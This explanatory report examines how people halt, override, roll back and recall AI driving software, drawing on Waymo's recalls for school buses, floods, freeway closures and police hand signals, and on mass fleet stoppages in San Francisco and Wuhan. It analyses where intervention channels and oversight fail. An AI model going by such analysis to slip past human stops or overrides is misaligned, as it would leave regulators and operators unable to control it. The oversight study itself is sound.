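# Remote Reset and Override of AI Software in Driverless Vehicles and Factory Automation

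## Ways to stop, override or repair a machine's software from outside

Embedded AI is AI software that controls a physical machine, such as a car, a factory robot or a process plant. When the software behaves wrongly, people may have to stop the machine, correct the program or get the work done some other way. These methods range from pressing a red button on the machine to withdrawing a regulator's permit. People call nearly all of them "kill switches", although some work instantly, others take months, and only a few change the software.

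In 2025, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, met a school bus that was letting children off in Georgia. *Investigation PE25013*, from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes how the taxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and away down its left side. It passed the bus's extended crossing arm, close to the students, and then the extended stop arm. No safety operator was aboard.

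The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its stopped buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that five incidents happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were arriving and leaving. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to ask whether Waymo had done so and whether it would file a recall. The district's police chief told CNN that Waymo "respectfully declined to stop operating", as quoted in Wilkins's *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* (2025). Neither letter could halt the cars, because Waymo controlled the command that reached them and disagreed about the risk.

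In a driverless car, the embedded AI is part of an automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive the vehicle without a human. An off switch is any way for people outside an AI system to halt it. An override is an outside command that replaces what the machine's software would have done.

### From the button on the machine to the regulator's permit

The means closest to the machine is the emergency stop, which a person triggers by hand to halt dangerous movement. On a large industrial machine, it is usually a button or pull cord that cuts the energy driving the motion. Most of the delay is the time the person beside the machine takes to notice the danger and reach the button. The stop depends on very little else working. Designers run a current through the switch while the machine is in use, so a broken wire also stops the machine.

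A bystander has no equally simple way to stop a moving car. On 6 November 2026, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to force it to slow. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California Department of Motor Vehicles, 2026) announces rules that require companies to give first responders access to a manual override, which presumably helps most once the car is standing still.

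Driverless vehicles can also stop themselves. An automated vehicle that cannot continue is designed to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state such as being parked on the shoulder. The onboard software starts the manoeuvre without waiting for a person or a radio link, but it needs working brakes and steering and enough of the driving system to find a place to stop. Shutting down the software while the vehicle is moving does not ensure a safe stop. In October 2021, a rounding error shut down the driving system of a Pony.ai test car, which hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). California now requires manufacturers to describe a "failure mitigation strategy" that brings the car to a controlled stop when the driving system can no longer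 reach a minimal risk condition.

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises a vehicle that continues to drive itself. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use it, and six answered that the onboard system stays in control and can refuse the advice. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote that the company's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only when they can find a safe way to do so. Waymo told Markey that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. It reported a median one-way signal delay of 150 milliseconds for US centres and 250 for those abroad, and an average wait for advice of "a matter of seconds".

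Waymo's agents answer requests that the driving system sends when it detects an ambiguous situation. They do not watch the cars, so a mistake that the software does not register as ambiguous may never reach a human. Waymo, Motional and Nuro all program their cars to come to a safe stop if the link fails.

Remote driving is direct steering, braking or acceleration of a vehicle by a person elsewhere. Tesla permits it as a last resort. According to its letter to Markey, operators can take over only at 2 mph or less and can then move the car at up to 10 mph. Tesla's driving system must grant access, after checks on the connection and the car's health. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move at 2 mph out of a fast lane and onto the shoulder, but as of February 2026 had never used it outside training. A 2024 California law requires that a remote operator be able to immobilise a car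 that is still moving, according to the California State Assembly paper.

A company can also send one command to its whole fleet. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that on 11 November 2026, the day California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, the company stopped freeway rides in every market that had them. Californian emergency officials can issue an emergency geofencing order, which tells driverless vehicles to leave or avoid a marked area. The company must direct its cars out within two minutes of receiving it. Because the company relays the order to its cars, the control room, the data link to each car and enough of the driving system to move the car away must all be working.

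An over-the-air update is new software sent to a machine by radio link, without a workshop visit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's timeline for fixing the school-bus fault. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September 2025, and its engineers traced the cause in October. A safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule on 30 October. The company installed it in stages on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The repair was complete eight weeks after the first known event, for a company that owned every vehicle and could reach them all.

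Rollback returns a machine to an earlier software version. It can be quicker than an update because the old version already exists. The school-bus behaviour first appeared in the release of 20 August, so rolling back would presumably have removed it, along with any improvements in that release. Both methods work only if the machine can accept and run the new installation, and an update also requires engineers who understand the fault.

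A recall is a manufacturer's formal declaration to a regulator that a product has a safety defect, together with its remedy. For software, the remedy is often an update, which may be installed before the recall is declared. Waymo decided on its school-bus recall on 2 December, fifteen days after the last car had received the fix. A recall therefore doesn't stop any vehicle by itself, but it puts the defect on the public record and gives the regulator a remedy to check. NHTSA opened a recall query into Waymo's remedy on 9 November 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). A recall query is an NHTSA investigation into whether a recall's remedy worked.

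The authority that permits a machine to operate is the furthest from it. Until April 2026, California's DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. It can now also reduce the number of cars or their hours, require a person on board, or narrow the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated driving system has approval to work. The freeway ban came five days after the incident with the Highway Patrol. Such an order has no physical effect until the company carries it out, and it applies only in California. Waymo itself decided to pause in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

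### Four acts behind one name

"Kill switch" suggests that one action settles the matter. It runs together four acts: halting, resetting, repairing and replacing.

Halting a machine stops its movement or service, and resetting it makes it ready to run again. A factory machine needs a manual reset, in which a person deliberately clears the stop so that someone can restart the machine. In a Tesla taxi, a remote centre can order a reboot. The same problem can recur after a reset because the program is unchanged. Repairing the machine means changing the program. Replacing the main system means handing control to a fallback system, which is simpler or independent. A human driver can be the fallback if one is still available and still in practice.

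Waymo's difficulties with freeway construction zones in 2026 show the difference between restricting a machine and repairing its software. The software could let a car enter a closed work zone and continue at speed. Waymo took its cars off the freeways in May, which NHTSA recorded as an interim measure while the remedy was being developed. The company decided on a recall on 8 June, began updating cars on 16 June and began to return to freeways on 25 June, according to the recall report filed with NHTSA (2026). On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101. The DMV noted that this happened after the corrective work that followed similar incidents in May, as reported in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

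Halting worked in May and again in November, but the repair in between did not last. Finding a substitute was comparatively easy because Waymo's cars could still use city streets, and the company put trained specialists behind the wheel for freeway testing. It would be harder at a chemical plant in the middle of a reaction, or in a town with no other buses.

### Why learned software is harder to repair than a faulty rule

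A fault in one diagnostic function caused the Pony.ai crash. The function could misread a harmless rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's position. The company corrected the code, and NHTSA accepted the remedy for the three affected cars.

Engineers train learned software on examples, adjusting a very large number of numerical parameters until the outputs fit. The software's response to a school bus comes from many parameters acting together, so there is no single line of code or parameter to correct. The same parameters also shape its response to delivery vans and fire engines. Retraining the software to do better in one situation can therefore change what it does in another, and engineers have to retest behaviour they did not mean to change.

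The usual defence is to build the driving system from separate modules for detecting objects, predicting what other road users will do and planning the path. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) explains that with fixed interfaces, engineers can verify each module independently and update one without securing the whole system again, as long as it performs to its specification. The paper adds that this stops working when prediction and planning influence each other, which better driving requires. The circular reasoning can then produce undesirable behaviour even when every value passed between modules is permissible. Systems that consist of one large learned model lack these modular checks.

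Waymo's school-bus fault arose when a change to one function led to dangerous behaviour in another, unchanged function. The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this problem before. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes determined that a car waiting at a school bus was in the way, and the car moved off. NHTSA's file does not establish whether the prediction method was a trained model, though Ullrich and colleagues describe learned prediction as widely used.

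A rule against passing a stopped school bus probably helps because the law is plain, and Waymo's remedy did give staying stopped priority over getting out of the way. If-then rules are inadequate in less clear-cut situations. Ullrich and colleagues give the example of a street with a school on one side and a waiting school bus on the other. The sensors detect a clear road, yet children may step out from between parked cars, and the right speed may depend on whether it is a school holiday.

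Nobody can list every such case in advance. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) acknowledges that automated vehicles can behave unexpectedly and recommends processes for improving their safety afterwards. Another safeguard is to leave the learned component unchanged and add a monitor that intervenes when that component errs. In industry, the monitor is often a safety controller, a separate computer that brings a machine or plant to a safe state when limits are crossed.

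### Five tests for an intervention

Whether a given means of intervention is worth having comes down to five questions.

1. Does the command arrive? Someone must have the authority to send it, and the link and the receiving equipment must work. Austin's school district failed at the first step, since it could ask but not command. A machine that stops by itself when it loses contact is less exposed to a broken link, at the price of stopping whenever the network does.

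2. Does it act in time? The hazard sets the limit. A car at 30 mph covers about 13 metres in a second, so it travels 2 metres during Waymo's median signal delay from a US centre and more than 60 while a person takes five seconds to reply. Onboard braking has to deal with the child in the road. An update that takes eight weeks can only protect the children who come later.

3. Is the resulting state safe? In October 2023 a car run by the company Cruise stopped after another driver had knocked a pedestrian into its path, and then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Even a car that stays put may be standing on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance, and California now makes companies report both. International rules are thinner here. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New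 global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Two months earlier a comment on the draft, SAE's *ADS* (2026), had pointed out that the text required no report when a car reached its fallback state in an unsafe place, and did not define such a place.

4. Does the fault stay away? NHTSA opened its recall query because most of the school-bus incidents under review happened after Waymo said that every car had the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. An answer to this test needs months of driving after the repair, and someone other than the manufacturer counting.

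5. Can only the right people use it? A channel that lets an engineer stop or steer a car could do the same for an intruder. Waymo and Tesla require hardware-based authentication from their remote staff, and May Mobility's system blocks expired or unauthorised commands. Aurora went further and built its trucks with no remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator, which shuts out attackers and Aurora's own staff alike. Security against misuse can cost some of the power to override.

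The embedding of AI in machines is "uncontrolled" when companies deploy the machines without means of intervention that together pass these five tests. No single means could pass all five, because an emergency stop does not repair a fault and a recall does not stop a moving car. The tests therefore apply to all the means available for a particular machine in a particular place, including the people and legal powers behind them.

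How well the software usually performs is also a separate question. Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. Such a record is relevant to how often people will need to intervene, but it doesn't show what happens when they do. People who accept the figure can still disagree about how much outside control the cars need.

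## Waymo's software recalls and whether the fixes held

Waymo has nearly ideal conditions for repairing embedded AI remotely. It owns all of its cars, can update the whole fleet's software in about two weeks, and must report safety defects under US law. Five recalls it filed between December 2025 and November 2026 are therefore a good guide to what over-the-air updates can achieve under favorable conditions. The recalls concern stopped school buses, flooded roads, freeway construction zones, closed freeway lanes, and junctions where police direct traffic by hand. In the first three cases, the same kind of problem recurred after Waymo had changed the software or restricted where the cars could drive.

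### The school bus recall

The school bus fault was a conflict between two functions. New predictions of what other road users would do triggered an old feature for clearing the way, so cars that had stopped for a bus drove on. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, the release that caused the fault was dated 20 August 2025 and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo identified this event as the first of its kind only later.

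Waymo took 38 days from that first event to decide on an urgent fix, 6 more to begin installing it and another 12 to reach the last of the 3,067 cars. It therefore spent more than two-thirds of the eight weeks noticing a pattern, working out the cause and preparing a correction, and a faster radio link would not have shortened that work. The installation was deliberately slow, since a staged rollout lets engineers catch a bad update before every car has it. Waymo reported no collisions but linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, three days before the rollout ended.

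Waymo could have reduced the risk during those weeks by keeping its cars parked around school hours. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* reported that the Austin district asked for a halt from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Violations in the city were then averaging 1.5 a week. Waymo declined the request, which would have taken its cars off Austin's roads for about eight hours a day, including most of both rush hours. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. A company that believes its cars are safer than the drivers who would replace them has a reason to keep them on the road while engineers work on a fix. But the children getting off the buses bore the risk, and their school district had no say in how Waymo compared its cars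 with human drivers.

The diagnosis may also have been incomplete. Waymo tied 12 citations to the August release, but Austin alone had counted 20 incidents by 5 December, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six incidents in that city since May, three months before the release. Some of these cars probably passed school buses for other reasons, which a correction aimed at the August conflict would not have addressed. Waymo included "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses in the same update but did not describe them.

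### What happened after the update

In early December Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers at this task, Axios reported. The incidents became rarer in Austin but did not end. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported 23 incidents in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January. Austin had recorded three new cases in the five or six school weeks since the beginning of December, compared with about eight expected at the autumn rate of 1.5 a week. That suggests the update helped, although the numbers are small and include only documented cases.

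At least one of the three had a cause outside the driving software. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened an inquiry into the Austin incidents on 23 January. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a school bus stop on East Oltorf Street at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three ordinary cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Six vehicles passed the bus during that stop, five of them driven by people.

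In this case the onboard system stopped and asked for help, as intended, but the response made things worse. A better prediction method would not have prevented this. The remedy would have to be something like clearer video for the agents, a second opinion before a car passes a possible school bus, or a rule that agents cannot release a car while its sensors detect a stop arm. However, that rule would also stop agents from correcting a car that has mistaken a parked bus for an active one.

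NHTSA opened its recall query on Friday 6 November 2026 and announced it the following Monday. The agency is to judge the remedy and "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", a phrase Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes from the opening document. Most of the incidents in NHTSA's earlier investigation happened after the rollout ended on 17 November 2025.

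Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) pointed out that the number of incidents after the fix is not public, but it is probably large. In the two districts' counts up to January, roughly 25 cases came before the end of the rollout and seven after it. If most of NHTSA's cases came after the rollout, the agency must know of many that neither district had reported by then.

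Most of the incidents came after the update, so it did not stop cars from passing school buses entirely. This majority is still weaker evidence against the update than it sounds, because the two periods differ in length. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the rollout, and almost 51 between the end of the rollout and the opening of the query. Even if the weekly rate had dropped by three-quarters, the longer period would contain more incidents, excluding school holidays.

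Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, which is relevant but does not settle whether the fix held. The statement implies that citations continued for up to four months after the fix. A citation also requires a camera or police officer in the right place, and the first event in Waymo's own timeline did not result in a citation. Schools were also closed for much of the summer. The absence of citations will be stronger evidence if it lasts through the 2026–27 school year.

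According to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires*, Waymo also said it would welcome further discussion of recall procedures for software that changes over time. Waymo has since installed newer software on the cars that received the November 2025 remedy, which makes later incidents hard to trace. An incident in the spring might come from a flaw in that remedy, a later release that undid it, or a problem that was there all along. Recall queries were designed for parts such as a replaced brake hose, which stays the same until someone removes it, so for software investigators also have to establish which version each car was running.

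Sources differ slightly on how many cars received the update. dpa-AFX's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) gives 2,895, the number covered by the query, but Waymo's filing and the NTSB both give 3,067, the number recalled. The accounts of the query don't explain the difference of 172. Waymo may have retired some of the cars in the year between the recall and the query.

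### Flooded roads

Waymo took the opposite approach to flooding and restricted the cars first. On 20 April 2026, an empty car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The driving system detected water that the car might not be able to cross, but it slowed the car and kept going.

That same day Waymo narrowed the operational design domain of its whole fleet. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company used weather-related controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The change took only hours because nobody had to retrain the software or find out why it slowed down for deep water instead of stopping. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall four days later.

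It was also only a stopgap, and NHTSA treated it as one. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA marked the remedy as "not supplied" and told Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

Avoiding floods this way depends on knowing where they will be. About a month after the restriction, flash floods caught several Waymo cars in Atlanta. One needed recovery and a handful of others got stuck for a time, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. The restriction may not have failed there, because it covered only faster roads and the affected streets may have been slower ones. Either way, the cars had encountered deep water again while their software still lacked a dependable response to it. Waymo then paused all service in Atlanta, and in May it also paused service in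 Texas.

The school bus fault affected releases from 20 August to 5 November 2025, so earlier versions existed without it. Waymo dated the flooding fault back to March 2022, the beginning of the period the recall covers, so there was no good version to roll back to. The engineers had to give the software an ability it had never had, and such work has no natural deadline.

### Freeway construction zones

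Waymo tried several times to stop its cars from entering closed freeway construction zones. The company had opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced "operational mitigations", including a better response to closures, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

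On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes where crews were working. Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo with his fiancée that month, told CBS that the car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights while police chased it. He recalled saying, "We're going to die right here in the Waymo" (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The car eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential area.

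Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. The recall that followed in June covered 3,871 cars, and all of them had new software by 29 June. The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, slowed the car when it might be inside one, and responded better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its procedures for avoiding planned closures and gave its remote assistance agents more scope to help a car that had entered one.

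The breadth of the package reflected some uncertainty about the fault. In the filing, Waymo attributed the behaviour to a misplaced priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, a failure to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first explanation would mean that the system registered the closure but drove in anyway because it rated another hazard as more dangerous. Treating both possible faults at once was sensible, but it makes a later recurrence hard to interpret, since any of half a dozen changes might have fallen short.

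Waymo began a gradual return to freeways on 25 June, and *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported it as news on 29 July. By then the company had restricted freeway driving twice, changed its procedures in April and rewritten the software in June. In September it extended freeway rides to Austin.

The three cars that drove into a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November were the first widely known sign that the problem had returned, but there had been earlier incidents. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that Waymo's next filing lists eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, the company adjusted where its cars could drive on freeways to reduce the risk. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* reports three more incidents on 9 November. California's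 freeway ban and Waymo's national pause followed on 11 November. The DMV called the driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety".

Even a restriction can fail if it is too narrow. Unlike taking the cars off freeways altogether, keeping them off only the stretches with known closures requires a complete and current list of closures, which is hard to maintain because road crews move cones during the night.

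Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, links the repeated failures to Waymo's move to "end-to-end" AI, which learns from examples instead of following rules that engineers write. In comments to The Verge, summarised by Clubic, he says that Waymo has stumbled over subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since the move. Something familiar in an unusual setting can confuse such a system. His explanation fits the events of 18 May, when cars drove through such gaps, and the difficulty of testing learned software piece by piece. But it is an outsider's inference, and Waymo's filings do not say which parts of the system are learned.

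Mistakes are worse at higher speeds. In city traffic, a car can usually handle a confusing situation by braking, but on a freeway it may be deep inside a work zone before a remote agent has read its request for help.

### When police give the instructions

California also based its order on the incident of 6 November, when a Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were carrying out a traffic break on a San Francisco freeway. As Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind them, so that somebody can clear debris or a crash from the road ahead. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California, but slowed down and stayed behind the police the first time it happened.

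A traffic break is in effect an override for human traffic, and it works because drivers who have never seen one can still guess what the police want. Officers directing traffic by hand at a junction rely on the same understanding, and Waymo's cars also had trouble following their signals.

According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an officer signalled a Waymo to stop at a junction on 8 May 2026, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The car acted as though the order to stop had lapsed once the officer was out of view, whereas a human driver would assume that it still applied.

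Waymo began sending out an update for this in mid-September and finished on 6 November, 182 days after the collision. It filed the recall on 19 November, the same day as the recall for closed freeway lanes. AutoSpies attributes the late paperwork partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how driverless cars should handle manual traffic control. Each recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars, Rivers (2026) reported on 30 November in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes a company spokesperson calling the recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach".

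In late November, Waymo still had no software remedy for closed lanes, and its cars remained off the freeways. To have California's restriction lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

### Repairing a behaviour or withdrawing the function

The table compares Waymo's five recalls by how long each measure took. The days run from the first event that the filings or reports describe, except for construction zones, where they run from the incursions of 18 May.

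| Recall | Cars | Days until first restriction | Days until all cars had a software fix | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses (25E084) | 3,067 | No restriction | 56 | Further incidents; recall query open |
| Flooded roads (26E026) | 3,791 | 0 | No final fix by 11 May 2026 | Cars caught in floodwater in Atlanta a month later |
| Construction zones (26E035) | 3,871 | 1 | 42 | Cars entered closed lanes again from October |
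| Closed freeway lanes (26E086) | 4,488 | 36 | No fix by late November 2026 | Three incidents after the first restriction, then full withdrawal |
| Police hand signals (26E087) | 4,488 | No restriction reported | 182 | No recurrence reported by late November |

Waymo could withdraw a function within a day of deciding to do so. Its engineers did not need to understand the fault, and outsiders could easily check the result. A driverless Waymo on a California freeway would clearly breach the order, and any passing motorist could film it. By contrast, nobody can see from the roadside whether a car has learned to interpret cones.

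Withdrawing freeway rides reduced Waymo's service, but the loss was bearable. Waymo had offered them for only a year, and CBS News quotes the company as saying it still provides more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets. The withdrawal also means that Waymo gains no driverless freeway experience to learn from. It partly fills that gap by testing on freeways with specialists on board, who can take over when a car heads for the cones.

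A company cannot avoid every fault by restricting where or when its cars drive. Austin's request was practical because school buses run at known hours, and floods are partly predictable. But a police officer may step into any junction after a crash or a power cut, so the only sure way to keep a car away from hand signals is to park it. Waymo had to choose between stopping the whole service and running it for six months with this known weakness, and it kept the service running.

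A software repair can last. If an update makes the system treat a closed lane as closed, the company doesn't have to maintain a map of every cone in five metropolitan areas. But in these cases, Waymo restored the freeway function when it believed the repair had worked, and the repair was then tested on the road.

A more cautious sequence would keep the restriction in place after the update and lift it gradually, first with specialists on board, then on a few freeways at night, when most lane closures happen, and only later for the public. Waymo did return in stages, but the filing gives dates without the results the cars had to achieve before each stage, and these are hard to determine from outside the company.

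### Evidence that a fix has held

The recall system is good at measuring whether a repair has reached the vehicles. In its letter on the flooding recall, NHTSA reminded Waymo that it must submit eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones. Such reports mainly cover how many vehicles have received the repair, which is useful when millions of owners have to bring their cars to a workshop and many never do. Waymo had updated every car before it filed the school bus recall, so the repair counted as complete on the first day, and NHTSA could not learn from the reports whether it worked.

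Judging whether a fix worked requires knowing how often cars met the hazard, because incident counts alone can mislead in either direction. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in the city tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per mile was falling. For school buses, the useful figure is the share of encounters with flashing lights or an extended arm in which the car remained stopped, before and after the update.

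Waymo has enough encounters to produce such a figure. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, said in January that the cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If *n* independent encounters pass without a failure, the true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/*n*. At 3,000 encounters a week, ten school weeks without a failure would put the rate below 1 in 10,000. This works only if every encounter is checked, because counting only those that led to a citation would make the rate look far too low.

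The assumption that trips are independent is harder to defend on freeways. Waymo told Fox Business in May that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, but the known failures came in clusters: five cars on 19 April, seven on 18 May, three on 5 November and three more on 9 November. All the cars run much the same software, so a layout of cones that defeats one car is likely to defeat the next. A thousand successful trips past the same well-marked roadworks therefore add little evidence. It would be more informative to count how many different closures the cars have handled, including badly marked ones, in rain, at night and at full freeway speed.

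Engineers can also test directly whether the original mechanism is gone by replaying the sensor recordings from the autumn 2025 incidents through the old and new software and checking whether the car now stays where it is. In its filing, Waymo referred to "successful validation" before the school bus update, and it presumably ran a similar test. A replay provides strong evidence about the particular conflict between prediction and priority, but weaker evidence about school buses in general, because the recordings contain only situations that have already gone wrong.

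The cause of each later incident has to be established before the remedy can be judged. A simple tally would count the 12 January case against it, although a human agent gave the wrong answer. If most of the later incidents also came from agents' errors, the prediction fix held and Waymo has a problem with remote assistance, but if they repeat the pattern of the previous autumn, the fix did not hold. NHTSA's query is supposed to establish which is the case, and its findings would also show whether the agency should have accepted a remedy confined to the cars' software.

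Finally, the fix has to keep working in later releases. The August 2025 change to prediction broke a behaviour that had caused no such problem before, and a later change could do so again. A single demonstration in November 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the software of November 2026. Waymo would need to rerun the school bus tests on each version before installing it, record which version each car was running at every encounter, and let someone outside the company inspect the test results and the records.

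Most of the data needed to check whether a fix worked is on Waymo's servers. NHTSA can demand this data, and did so in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to determine the scope of the school bus problem and find similar incidents. Outside checks are rarer. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm, and they recorded further violations after Waymo said it had repaired the fleet. No comparable cameras record how Waymo's vehicles behave around freeway cones at night.

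## Fleets that stopped at once in San Francisco and Wuhan

Waymo's recalls dealt with cars that kept driving when they should have stopped, but driverless fleets have also caused trouble by stopping. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars waited at junctions where the traffic lights were out for human responses that came late. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan, some on elevated expressways, and some passengers sat in them for nearly two hours.

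The San Francisco cars stopped as they were designed to, and the Wuhan cars probably did too. A car that stops when it is unsure usually protects the people in and around it, but many cars stopping in the same hour can block ambulances and fire engines.

### Why the cars asked about dark traffic lights

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went out. Waymo's driving system treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and takes its turn. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

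Sometimes, though, a car sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it could go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new. A light that looks dark may be working but hard for the cameras to see, or a police officer may be directing traffic. A wrong guess could cause a crash, while a check takes a few seconds if somebody answers promptly. The checks are little burden for a small fleet that only occasionally meets a broken signal.

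That reasoning assumes that the cars need help at different times, but in a power cut they all meet the same problem at once. Waymo (2026) described such a case in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi passenger services. Some traffic signals were out from noon, but the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for help rose far above their usual volume and the answers slowed. Cars that had asked for help stayed at the junction because Waymo designed them to wait for the reply.

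The filing lists 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transport authority, SFCTA, both reported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. But only 829 Waymo cars spent any time in the area, so the average was about two stops per car over 11 hours. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion or erratic drivers.

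More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, at most 64, someone had to retrieve the car. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and first responders made two, while SFCTA put the total at 63 or more. The city's records suggest that first responders moved more cars than Waymo knew, since they documented doing so in at least four incidents.

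### The queue, as a worked example

Waymo confirmed in a letter to Senator Markey that about 70 remote assistants are usually on duty, but it has not published its staffing on the night of the blackout. The following calculation therefore only illustrates how such a queue behaves, and its service times are invented.

Suppose all 829 cars are waiting at once and each of 70 assistants needs one minute per request. Together the assistants answer 70 requests a minute, so the last car blocks its junction for about 12 minutes.

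After that the cars reach more dark signals. If each car sent a new request every three minutes, about 276 requests would arrive per minute against a capacity of 70. The queue would eventually stop growing, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If *c* assistants take *s* minutes per request and a car drives for *T* minutes between requests, the staff can keep at most *cT*/*s* cars moving. Here that is 70 × 3 / 1, or 210 cars. The other 619 would be stopped at junctions, each for nearly nine minutes per request.

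Sending more cars into the area would then only lengthen the queue. To keep all 829 moving, Waymo would need either at least 276 assistants, about four times as many, or cars that request help a quarter as often. Reducing the requests is far easier on the Saturday before Christmas than finding 200 more trained people.

The real queue was probably shorter, because the 829 cars were not all in the area at once and crossed many signals without a long stop. But the 70 assistants also serve Waymo's other cities, and the system sends each request only to someone certified for that type.

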